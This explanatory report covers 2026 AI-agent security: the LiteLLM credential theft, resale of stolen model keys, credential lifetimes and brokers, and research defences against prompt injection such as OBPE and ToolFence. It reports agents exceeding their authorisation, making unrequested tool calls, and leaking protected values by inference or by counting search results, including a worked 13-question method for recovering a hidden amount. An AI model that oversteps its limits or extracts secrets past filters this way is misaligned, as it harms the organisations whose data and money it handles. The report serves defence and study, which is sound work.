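eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) attributes a much larger figure, 195 terabytes, to a report by Mocchis. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of the* (2026) instead connects it with Hudson Rock, whose own analysis mentions only the 153-gigabyte archive. The larger figure is nearly 1,300 times the smaller, a gap that compression is unlikely to explain. The smaller figure has better support. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont says he has confirmed that data from several affected organisations is genuine.

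A company on CloudSEK's list may not have lost any secrets. The list shows 2,242 build runs but no secrets for Volkswagen, and 3,459 secrets for X, formerly Twitter. CloudSEK asks readers to describe the listed companies as potentially exposed unless someone has verified a compromise. Its data also covers builds that ran the compromised scanners Trivy and KICS, so some of the 2,500 companies may never have installed the malicious LiteLLM.

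Other companies may have lost secrets without appearing on any list. Hudson Rock has identified the owners of only 27% of the files, assuming each record of a build run is one file. Many of the others contain passwords and cloud keys but no company name, so nobody can warn the owner. An email address in a file can also point to the wrong company. One file contained an address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the build belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. A company that ran one of the malicious versions should therefore replace its secrets even if a search of these lists finds nothing.

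Nearly five months after the theft, Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the organisation insisted that it had rotated them. A likely explanation is that it had created new keys without disabling the old ones. His test does not show what share of the stolen keys still worked. In some cases, Wiz saw attackers using stolen credentials to explore victims' systems within 24 hours of the theft, according to Assured Intelligence (2026).

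### Resale of stolen model access

A stolen model API key is easy to sell because the buyer needs no access to the victim's files or systems. The security company Sysdig described this trade in 2024 and called it LLMjacking. The attackers it observed used a script to check stolen credentials against ten AI services. The script found out what each credential could do and how much use it allowed, without running a real query. Sysdig estimated that a victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers looking to sell on*.

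By early 2025, sellers were pooling keys from many victims behind a proxy, a server that receives a customer's prompt and forwards it with one of the stolen keys. Sysdig found one proxy with 55 DeepSeek keys, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. Spreading prompts over many keys keeps each victim's bill low enough to escape notice, so an alert for a sudden jump in spending may miss the theft. A low fixed spending limit on each key would still cap the loss.

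Unit 42 reported in 2026 that resellers offer stolen access at a steep discount through proxies known as transfer stations. It found companies that had lost millions of dollars before they noticed, according to Business Standard. Developer accounts are especially valuable to thieves because they often have high spending limits and can create new API keys. If a thief has used such an account to create a second key, replacing the original key doesn't end the theft.

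### Rotation, expiry and revocation

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and makes the old one invalid. Expiry ends a credential at a time fixed when it was issued, without anyone having to act. Revocation ends it earlier, but somebody has to request it and the service has to enforce it. Many services check a signed token's signature and expiry date locally, without checking whether the authorisation server has revoked it. At those services, a revoked token can keep working until it expires.

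Suppose the software company wants to replace the key with which its payment server calls the bank. If it disabled the old key first, every payment would fail until all its programs had the new one. A planned rotation avoids this by letting both keys work for a short time:

1. List every program that uses the old key, including jobs that run only at night or at the end of the month.
2. Issue a new key with the same permissions or narrower ones.
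3. Give the new key to each program and confirm that its requests succeed.
4. Watch the bank's logs until no program uses the old key.
5. Revoke the old key.
6. Send a harmless request with the old key and confirm that the bank refuses it.

The last step takes a minute and would catch the mistake that Beaumont's test exposed. Some services allow only one key at a time, and for those the company has to schedule a short outage.

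After a theft, the company should revoke the stolen key immediately and accept some failed payments, because the thief can use the old key for as long as it works alongside the new one. It also has to remove the intruder before it hands out new keys, or the intruder may copy those too. Trend Micro reports that Aqua Security acknowledged this possibility after its slow rotation in March.

A malicious LiteLLM package could read every secret on the machine where it was installed. CloudSEK therefore advises companies to replace the cloud, database and source-code credentials on that machine as well as the model keys, without waiting for evidence of misuse.

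### The key LiteLLM did not revoke

After the March attack, LiteLLM deleted or rotated all the affected keys and related ones, according to Dholakia and Jaff. In October, attackers used a different key to publish another malicious release. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that LiteLLM itself had published by mistake. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) gives the sequence from their analysis:

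1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for running agents. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The platform's agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository.
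3. The attacker ran build jobs that stole secrets, and obtained the tokens of two engineers.
4. A release had required approval from an account locked to one device. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the release and another to approve it.
5. On 21 October, the pipeline published LiteLLM 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for less than two hours.

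LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had found the tokens in a gateway's logs, but withdrew parts of that account two days later. Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of affected organisations is probably lower, because one company's automated builds can download a package many times.

The master key still worked 136 days after LiteLLM published it. If each master key had expired after 90 days, the published one would have stopped working by 25 August at the latest, even though the team had forgotten to revoke it. A token limited to proposing changes in one repository would also have given the attacker far less access in step 2.

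### What a shorter lifetime buys

Suppose a credential works for a time T after its owner receives it, and a thief copies it at a random moment t during that time. The thief has T − t left. Averaged over all possible moments, this is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2.

A thief who copies a 90-day key can use it for 45 days on average, and a thief who copies a one-hour token can use it for 30 minutes. In the worst case, the thief copies the credential just after its owner receives it and can use it for its full lifetime, T.

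A thief also needs time to sort and try stolen credentials. After a delay u shorter than T, the chance that the credential still works is 1 − u/T. In October, attackers began testing stolen Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys about four and a half hours after the theft. Beaumont's test in August came roughly 150 days after the March theft. The table applies the formula to both delays.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Still works after 4.5 hours | Still works after 150 days |
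|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 182.5 days | More than 99.9% | 59% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.8% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 81% | 0% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Replacing a key every 90 days would therefore have protected a company from someone who found the March archive in August, but hardly at all from the attackers in October. One-hour tokens would have protected it from both. But attackers can shorten the delay by having the malware test each credential as soon as it finds one.

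The overlap in a planned rotation gives the thief more time to use a stolen key. If the old key keeps working for a period d after the company issues its replacement, the thief's average time becomes T/2 + d. An extra day makes little difference for a 90-day key, but an extra hour would triple the average for a one-hour token, from 30 minutes to 90.

A short token lifetime doesn't stop a thief who acts quickly. A payment takes seconds, and a thief whose token has permission to create keys or user accounts can turn half an hour of access into months. After validating the AWS keys in October, the attackers listed the users, roles and access keys in a small number of accounts. An agent's token should therefore not have permission to create other credentials.

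### An intruder who can request new tokens

The T/2 calculation assumes that the thief copies one token and leaves. An intruder who stays on the machine can simply request another token whenever the old one expires. If the intruder stays for a time S and requests a fresh token just before leaving, access lasts for

S + T.

Suppose malware runs for 11 days on a machine that can request one-hour tokens. The intruder has access for 11 days and one hour. Cutting the token's lifetime to five minutes would shorten this by only 55 minutes.

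The malicious `agent-framework` releases of November tried to do this by requesting new tokens from Azure and GitHub. According to Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen of Coder therefore calls replacing stored passwords and keys an incomplete response. He advises companies to delete each build environment after its job and to use credentials that expire within an hour. Deleting the environment also removes the malware, which reduces S, and the short lifetime reduces T. This suits build jobs that finish in minutes, but an agent that runs for weeks needs another defence.

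### Credential brokers

A credential broker holds the real secret and adds it to approved requests, so the agent never has a copy. With a broker for the bank key, a payment would go as follows:

1. The assistant's machine receives a session token that works only at the broker.
2. The model proposes a payment, and the host sends it to the broker with the session token.
3. The broker checks the session and compares the requested operation with those the assistant may use.
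4. The broker adds the bank key and sends the request to the bank's address, which it takes from its own settings.
5. The broker removes anything secret from the bank's reply and returns the rest.

Malware that searches the assistant's machine won't find the bank key, and the company can rotate the key in one place. The malware can still send requests through the broker while it is on the machine, but the company can stop these requests by cancelling the session.

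A broker doesn't help if the agent is misled. If the hidden line in the supplier's email has changed the account number, the broker adds the genuine key and the bank pays, unless the broker also checks the recipient and where the data came from.

A broker also puts many secrets in one place. LiteLLM's gateway is a broker for model API keys, and the security company Check Point found that any user of a vulnerable gateway could redirect its requests to their own server and capture the keys. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.9, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (2026). A fixed destination, as in step 4, prevents this kind of theft. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, Wiz ran decoy AI services for 90 days and saw attackers try to extract credentials from them. Even so, one broker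 is easier to watch and patch than copies of the same keys on fifty machines, as long as it isn't open to the public internet with a default password.

### Tokens bound to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A key-bound token works only with a private key that the client keeps to itself. OAuth has a standard for this called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP):

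1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It requests a token and proves that it has the private key. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the type of request, the address and the time.
4. The service verifies the signature with the public key, compares that key with the fingerprint and rejects the call if they don't match.

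A thief who finds such a token in a log can't use it, because the log doesn't contain the private key. But a client that stores the private key in a file beside the token may lose both to the same malware. A security chip can hold the key so that no program can copy it.

Binding the token to a key doesn't reduce S, because malware on the machine may still be able to use the chip to sign. Binding can remove most of the extra T, since the intruder can't take the key off the machine. An intruder could sign statements with future times before leaving, but the service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include a recent random value supplied by the service.

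If Context.ai had kept the keys in its servers' hardware and Google had required signatures made with them, key-bound tokens would have been useless to the thief once the company shut those servers down. Key-bound tokens protect users only at services that check the binding. They also don't stop a manipulated agent, because its host program has the right key and signs the harmful request.

### Removing the right to request tokens

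A company can also take away a machine's permission to request tokens. A machine that only tests code doesn't need an identity that can open the company's key vault. If the company removes that permission before an attack, malware on the machine can't get a token that opens the vault. If it removes the permission during an attack, the intruder can use existing tokens for at most T longer, even if they are still on the machine. StepSecurity warns that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens a provider has already issued, so it advises victims to review which identities their machines can use and what those identities may do.

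Some machine still has to do the privileged work, such as signing LiteLLM's releases. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases with short-lived certificates instead of a stored key, much as PyPI's Trusted Publisher replaced its long-lived upload token. But LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious release in October, and it would have obtained a certificate for that release too.

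After finding malware on an agent's machine, the company should first disconnect the machine and remove its permission to request tokens. It should then revoke the existing tokens and every secret the machine could read, and look for keys or accounts that the intruder created. It should issue replacements from a different computer and put them only on a newly built machine, since malware on the old one could copy them too.

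## August to November 2026: what checking every action achieves and costs

Replacing stolen credentials does not stop an agent from misusing a valid one. A check on every tool call can, but in mid-2026 developers using three well-known frameworks had to add that check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the agent toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it.

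LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a key with limited scope, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default path changed the merchant's payout account to the attacker's.

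The audit covers particular versions and didn't test any live service. Developers can add approval steps to these frameworks, so a product built on one of them isn't necessarily vulnerable. Mellafe Zuvic is also promoting a remedy, ScopeGate, which checks accounts against a fixed list, limits amounts and refuses everything else. Even a simple limit on amounts needs careful testing. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for invalid arithmetic, because that value is never greater than any limit.

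### A ceiling set by the data's owner

In August 2026, Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda published Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a proxy their company built to sit between an agent and the services it uses. The proxy keeps its policies where the agent can't change them, and it filters both what the agent sends to a service and what the service returns.

Two people may write policies for the same agent. The owner of the data, for example North's finance manager, sets a ceiling on what any agent may read or change. The developer of one agent can then write a second policy that lowers the ceiling for that agent. A call to list invoices goes through these steps:

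1. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call. The model can't supply or alter it.
2. A connector, a piece of code written for the particular service, translates the call into an operation and the records and fields it concerns.
3. The proxy denies the call unless an owner's rule permits it. Either policy can still deny a permitted call or hold it until somebody approves it.
4. The proxy narrows the request. It might add a condition that limits the search to this year's invoices, or cap the number of results.
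5. When the service replies, the proxy removes records and fields that the agent may not see, masks others, and searches the remaining text for patterns such as passwords. Only then does the reply enter the model's context.

OBPE combines two policies by keeping only what both allow, so the second can only narrow the first. Progent needs a solver to ensure this. If the owner caps results at 100 and the developer caps them at 20, the agent gets 20. A developer's rule that permits reading salaries has no effect unless the owner's policy also permits it. The token's scope sets a further limit.

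This guarantee doesn't help if the owner sets the ceiling too high or the connector leaves out a sensitive field. Writing connectors also takes work, because the proxy has to distinguish the parts of a reply. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared the structure of their results.

### The OBPE experiment

Millstone and colleagues built imitations of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which manages IT requests. They wrote 71 tasks and tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They ran each task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and configuration, for 3,621 trials in total. The main comparison tested the agent with and without OBPE, and its prompt contained six data-handling rules in both cases.

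The main measure of safety was trace failures, which the test software identified from its logs. A trace failure occurred if protected data entered the model's context, the answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change went through.

| Outcome | Minimal prompt | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
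| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The six rules made the agents reveal less in their answers but barely changed what the agents read, so a secret could still leak through a later tool call.

With OBPE, the agents fulfilled fewer tasks, but a larger share of trials were safe and useful. This is possible because a task counts as fulfilled even if the agent broke the rules to do it. In a typical hundred trials, the agents fulfilled 79 tasks without OBPE and 61 with it, while the number of safe and useful trials rose from 22 to 59.

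OBPE was supposed to prevent some of the unfulfilled tasks. Twelve of the 71 tasks requested an operation that the policy denied or held for approval, so no agent behind OBPE could fulfil them. The agents fulfilled about 73% of the other 59 tasks, so OBPE may also have prevented some legitimate work.

The percentages in the table give more weight to scenarios that appeared in several tasks. Millstone and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 35 groups of related scenarios and gave each group equal weight. With this weighting, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points and raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). When a second model judged the same results, the rise was 19.1 points.

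Filtering the replies provided much of the protection. In a separate comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 46.7% of trials had no trace failure when OBPE controlled only which calls and records to allow. Removing sensitive fields as well raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and blocking forbidden edits raised it to 88.6%, and searching the remaining text for secrets raised it to 100%. Only allowing or denying each call would have missed many of these leaks, because a permitted record can contain a forbidden field.

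On 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker that could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without OBPE and in 2 of 227 with it.

The results are strong, but they come from the company that built the product, and the researchers wrote the tasks mainly to trigger the policy. They used models to judge which answers were useful, with no human check. In 116 trials, a fault made the imitation services mishandle some narrowed queries, although excluding those trials changed the safety result by less than a point. The production version can hold a call until a person approves it, but the experiment didn't test this.

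### Limits drawn from the user's request

An owner's ceiling stays the same from task to task. If it lets the assistant pay any approved supplier, the assistant can pay the wrong one. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, instead derive the limits from each request. When the clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, their design would work roughly like this:

1. Before the agent reads any email, a separate model reads the clerk's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a set of permissions, each of which names a tool, a maximum number of uses and an allowed source for every sensitive argument.
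2. The clerk named no accounts, so the permission for `pay_invoice` requires the recipient and the amount to come from the result of `read_invoice`.
3. When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary software checks that both values appear in that result and that a use remains. It reserves the use before running the call.
4. If the hidden line in the email has changed the account number, the check fails, because that number came from `read_inbox`.
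5. If the agent needs a step that the first model didn't foresee, an isolated model reviews the proposal and may grant a new permission. The software then checks the call as before.

On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. When there were no attacks, the task completion rate fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as with no defence, compared with almost 13 times as long with CaMeL.

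Checking argument values mattered most. On a different benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, removing these checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Disallowing new permissions during the job cut task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy may come from a model at any stage, so he would object to step 1. The first model in ToolFence never reads a stranger's text, which removes the most obvious danger, but it can still misinterpret the clerk's request. Its permissions are also only as good as that request. In one set of tests, every attack that got through the complete check came from a single task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

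*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares general rules before deployment and uses the user's request only to decide which tools and resources the task needs. Some rules always apply, such as a ban on sending data outside the company in response to planted text. Others impose a condition, such as getting the user's approval when the agent isn't sure of the recipient.

For the main tests, GPT-5.5 proposed these rules from descriptions of tools, ordinary tasks and records of earlier failures. A solver searched for any combination of facts in which the rules would allow a call that broke a stated security requirement. If it found one, GPT-5.5 had to revise the rules. People also reviewed the rules, and the process ran for ten rounds.

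During a job, ordinary software applies the rules, but another model supplies some of the labels they use, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The solver's proof covers the rules but not these labels, so a wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision.

The table shows results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

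| Defence | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Progent is arguably the better choice on AgentDojo, while ActGov performs much better on AgentDyn. But ActGov learned from half of each benchmark's attack cases, with human help, and its designers ran the rival systems themselves. In ToolFence's tests, CaMeL had a completion rate of 43.1% on AgentDojo with a different model, so the rivals' figures depend heavily on the setup.

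ActGov's rules also don't transfer well. When Zhang and colleagues used rules prepared on AgentDojo for tasks from AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 60% to 10%. A company that adds new tools would have to prepare the rules again.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

An agent can do more than its task requires even when no one is attacking it. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 720 requests across eight areas, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. They then determined the smallest set of tools that the literal wording of each request required. For example, "Check my balance" needs one call to read the current account, but an agent may also fetch recent transactions and card details.

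Seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families made between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many calls as necessary. They made almost exactly the necessary number when requests were precise, but 2.7 times that number when requests were vague. Changing how much randomness the models used had no measurable effect.

The OverAct study suggests that the models treat missing a useful tool as worse than calling a useless one. Let θ be the model's estimate of the probability that the request needs a certain tool, m the cost of leaving out a necessary call and e the cost of an extra one. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost when (1 − θ)e < θm, which gives

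θ > e / (e + m).

If leaving out a necessary call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the model calls any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. This explanation fits the measurements, but the paper presents it as an interpretation and doesn't examine how the models decide.

People rated 340 of the extra calls and judged 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. When the request was precise, they judged 93% unwanted.

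Listing in the prompt only the tools a task needed removed nearly all the excess. When the list included spare tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Another method, SelfAudit, has the model justify each planned call and then delete those that the request doesn't support. This cut unnecessary access to personal data by 43%, but the share of necessary calls that the model made also fell, from 94% to 89%. Asking for justifications without deleting any calls increased the excess. SelfAudit relies on the agent's model to filter its own calls, so it isn't an enforcement point.

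In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents also exceeded their authorisation in tests. An agent's limits therefore have to hold against the agent itself as well as outsiders.

### What wrong refusals cost

A checker that refuses legitimate calls only rarely can still ruin long tasks. If it wrongly refuses each call with probability p, the refusals are independent, and one refusal stops the job, then the chance of wrongly stopping a task with n calls is

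1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Wrong refusals per call | 5-call task | 50-call task | 200-call task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

A checker that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls would stop about 39% of 50-call tasks. To keep that below 5%, it could wrongly block only about one in a thousand legitimate calls.

If the agent can recover from four out of five wrong refusals by finding another legitimate way to continue, only 0.2% of calls end the task, and the chance of failing a 50-call task falls to about 10%.

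None of these systems' tests measures such low rates. Li and colleagues found that ToolFence's checks accepted all 227 legitimate proposals in one test. Even if those proposals were a random sample of ordinary work, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.3% (at 95% confidence), and that rate would stop nearly half of all 50-call tasks. The other tests were smaller. Mellafe Zuvic tried ten harmless calls with ScopeGate, and only five of the OBPE tasks needed no intervention. A company can measure the rate for its own work by running the checker in log-only mode first.

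### Asking a person

A person can know things that no policy contains. For example, the clerk can phone a supplier to confirm that it has changed banks. Careful human review also stopped every attack in Progent's tests.

Permission requests become a problem when the system makes too many. If the assistant does ten 50-call tasks a day and asks about every call, the clerk has to answer 500 requests. At ten seconds each, that takes 83 minutes, and nearly every answer will be yes. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic article as evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. Most requests are legitimate, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does give them a reason to stop reading. Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers start approving requests without checking them, and advise companies to review the policy when the number of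 requests grows.

Human approval works best for a few consequential calls, such as the first payment to a new account. The request should show the new account beside the one in North's records. The approval should cover only that payment, so that the agent can't get approval for one account and then pay another.

### Asking a second model

A second model can check every action without fatigue, including steps that no rule covers. In ToolFence's tests with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that judged every call cut the attack success rate from 45.4% to 7.0%, while ToolFence's mixture of fixed checks and occasional judgments cut it to 5.1%. Jobs took 3.6 times as long with the constant judge and 1.8 times as long with ToolFence. The judge alone achieved most of the reduction, so a company without the staff to write policies could reasonably start with one.

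A judge has to act before the call runs. Millstone and colleagues tested a model that reviewed only the agent's messages to the user. Trace failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the agent had already read the protected data or made the forbidden change. This result isn't evidence against a judge that examines calls before they run.

An attacker can also try to persuade the judge. ToolFence isolates its reviewer from the agent's conversation, but in some long attacks the planted instructions made a harmful step look necessary for the task, and the reviewer could grant too broad a permission. It is therefore safer to have a judge decide unusual cases within fixed permission limits than to have it set those limits.

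### Giving the agent freedom inside a sandbox

A company can also let the agent take any action on an isolated machine and control only what leaves that machine. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and the table above shows how even a good checker would affect a job of that size. With a sandbox, the company doesn't have to predict which commands the job will need, and it can restore a copy if the agent deletes the wrong file there.

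None of the experiments above compared this arrangement with checking every call. Shah and Kathrotia cite two relevant findings. Saving the whole system's state after each change let an agent undo damage to its files, which rewinding the conversation alone did not. Holding external actions in a queue until they were validated reduced irreversible mistakes.

A sandbox can't undo a payment or recall an email. The invoice assistant does its important work through the bank and the mail server, so nearly all of its risk comes from calls that leave the sandbox, and those still need a check. But a sandbox may be enough for a coding agent with no production credentials, until the agent asks to publish its code.

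### Permitted answers that reveal a secret

OBPE kept protected email addresses out of the model's context, but in 4 of the 1,065 trials with the full system, the agent's answer still contained one. The agents had inferred each address from the person's name and the company's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why they wouldn't disclose it.

In another trial, the agent searched on the hidden email field and read the number of matches. A search for "@partner" returned two matches, and searches for "yara" and "singh" returned one each. Every reply was permitted and contained no email address. The automatic measure recorded no failure, but one of the two judging models identified the leak.

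The same method works on amounts. Suppose the assistant is not allowed to see what North owes a certain supplier but is allowed to count the supplier's invoices above any given sum. If there is one invoice, for a whole number of pounds from 1 to 8,192, the assistant can first ask how many invoices exceed £4,096. Each answer halves the range, so the assistant can work out the exact amount after 13 questions, since 2¹³ = 8,192.

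Checking each call separately can't stop this, because no single answer reveals the secret. Millstone and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, or limiting how many related questions an agent may ask. Banning every search on a hidden field would be simpler, but the policy may need that field to determine which records the agent can see.

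### Harmful sequences of allowed calls

A £5,000 limit per payment doesn't stop an agent from paying the same £4,900 invoice twice. ToolFence handles this by counting uses. ScopeGate can require each payment to carry a unique key from a trusted source, so the payment service can recognise a repeat.

Longer attacks are harder to stop because each step can look like a sensible consequence of the one before. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which the attacker spreads a misleading story over several records, attacks against Qwen3-max succeeded 76.3% of the time with no defence and 29.4% of the time with ToolFence, the best result of the 11 defences tested on that model.

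One response is to check the order of calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a graph of the steps a task needs. Ordinary software blocks calls to tools outside the graph and to tools whose earlier steps aren't complete. A further check predicts which later steps a call would unlock, but it never stopped a malicious call in the evaluation. For 30 seconds after rejecting a call, the software also flags any call that reuses the same text, but lets it run.

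The benefit of tracking order depends on the work. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, tested customer-service agents built on GPT-5.4 and measured the share of tasks that an agent got right in all four attempts. In telecoms support, the share was 19% without a guard, 20% with a guard that examined only calls that change something, and 61% with a system that tracked the whole procedure. The agent there has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, often without making any change that the simpler guard would examine. For airline bookings, the simpler guard raised the share from 46% to 58%, and tracking the procedure added only four more points.

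These tasks mostly measured whether agents followed company procedure. PolicyGuide doesn't reliably stop unauthorised changes. It relies on a model to decide which steps are complete, and after blocking one unauthorised change, it won't block another until the customer's next message, so an agent can make the change by immediately repeating the call.

Any rule about earlier actions needs a reliable record of them, and the model's context isn't a reliable one. When a conversation grows too long, the host program often replaces older parts with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. A summary could omit the clerk's instruction not to pay a disputed invoice. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the host to store approvals and unfinished obligations outside the prompt, where the agent can't change them.

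Ordinary logs may not be enough either. When researchers replayed existing records of agents' work through a monitor, the records rarely included approvals and never included the time of an action. The monitor could not have used them to enforce a daily limit of £10,000 or to tell whether one approval had covered two payments. To enforce such rules, the host has to record who approved each payment, when, and how many times the agent has used that approval.

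## 2026: official guidance and tests of the whole system

Researchers usually test one defence at a time, but the software company behind the invoice assistant needs all four to work together. In 2026, several governments published advice on securing agents, but it mostly describes which protections a company should have and gives much less detail on how to check whether they work.

### NIST's questions

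NIST, the US standards institute, is working on agents in two places. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The Federal Register notice (2026) gave the public until 9 March to respond and listed technical guidelines for measuring and improving security as one of the request's purposes.

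In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The project would apply existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to agents inside companies, but not to agents from untrusted outside sources.

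The paper sets out questions rather than rules: how to give an agent the least privilege when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. It covers checks on tool calls and credential handling, but not tenant isolation or dependency testing.

The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, calls the project "planned". In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still called it "potential" and listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page's title uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously,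 but nine months after the paper it was still deciding what the project should include.

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post that draws on the comments, Fisher and Galluzzo criticise the common habits of sharing personal passwords with agents, storing long-lived keys in settings files, granting broad access and running agents under users' own computer accounts. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived tokens that are each valid for a single audience.

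The post raises the same concern that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. It also warns that MCP's way of requesting more information from the user during a task could be used to request a password.

None of this is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks influence supervisors and procurement standards, especially in regulated sectors such as finance. A bank might therefore ask the software company about the frameworks before agreeing to accept the assistant's payments.

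### National cyber agencies, OWASP and the law

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the full text. It covers three of the four defences directly:

- Companies should check identity and authority on every request, at one central decision point.
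- Credentials should expire when the job ends, and high-impact actions should need credentials issued just before use.
- Agents should use only approved tools in approved versions, and companies should keep an inventory of components.

The guidance also recommends isolating agents from one another, but it doesn't discuss customers who share a system. A company could follow that advice and still keep North's and South's invoices in one badly filtered table.

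The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the invoice assistant's payments. Elsewhere they allow high-impact actions if a person approves them first, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The guidance is general and carries a disclaimer that it shouldn't be treated as legal advice.

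In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed this with a notice on agents used for cyber defence, calling for ways to halt an agent and reverse its actions. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the notice's recommendations also include validating third-party tools and dependencies before deployment.

The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a professional community known for its ranked lists of software risks, has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The joint guidance includes it as further reading and recommends that companies use OWASP's work on generative AI when they map possible attacks. The agencies caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications focuses on model weaknesses and may miss attacks that only agents face. Companies can use these voluntary lists to choose what to test,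 but not to determine whether a particular system resists the risks listed.

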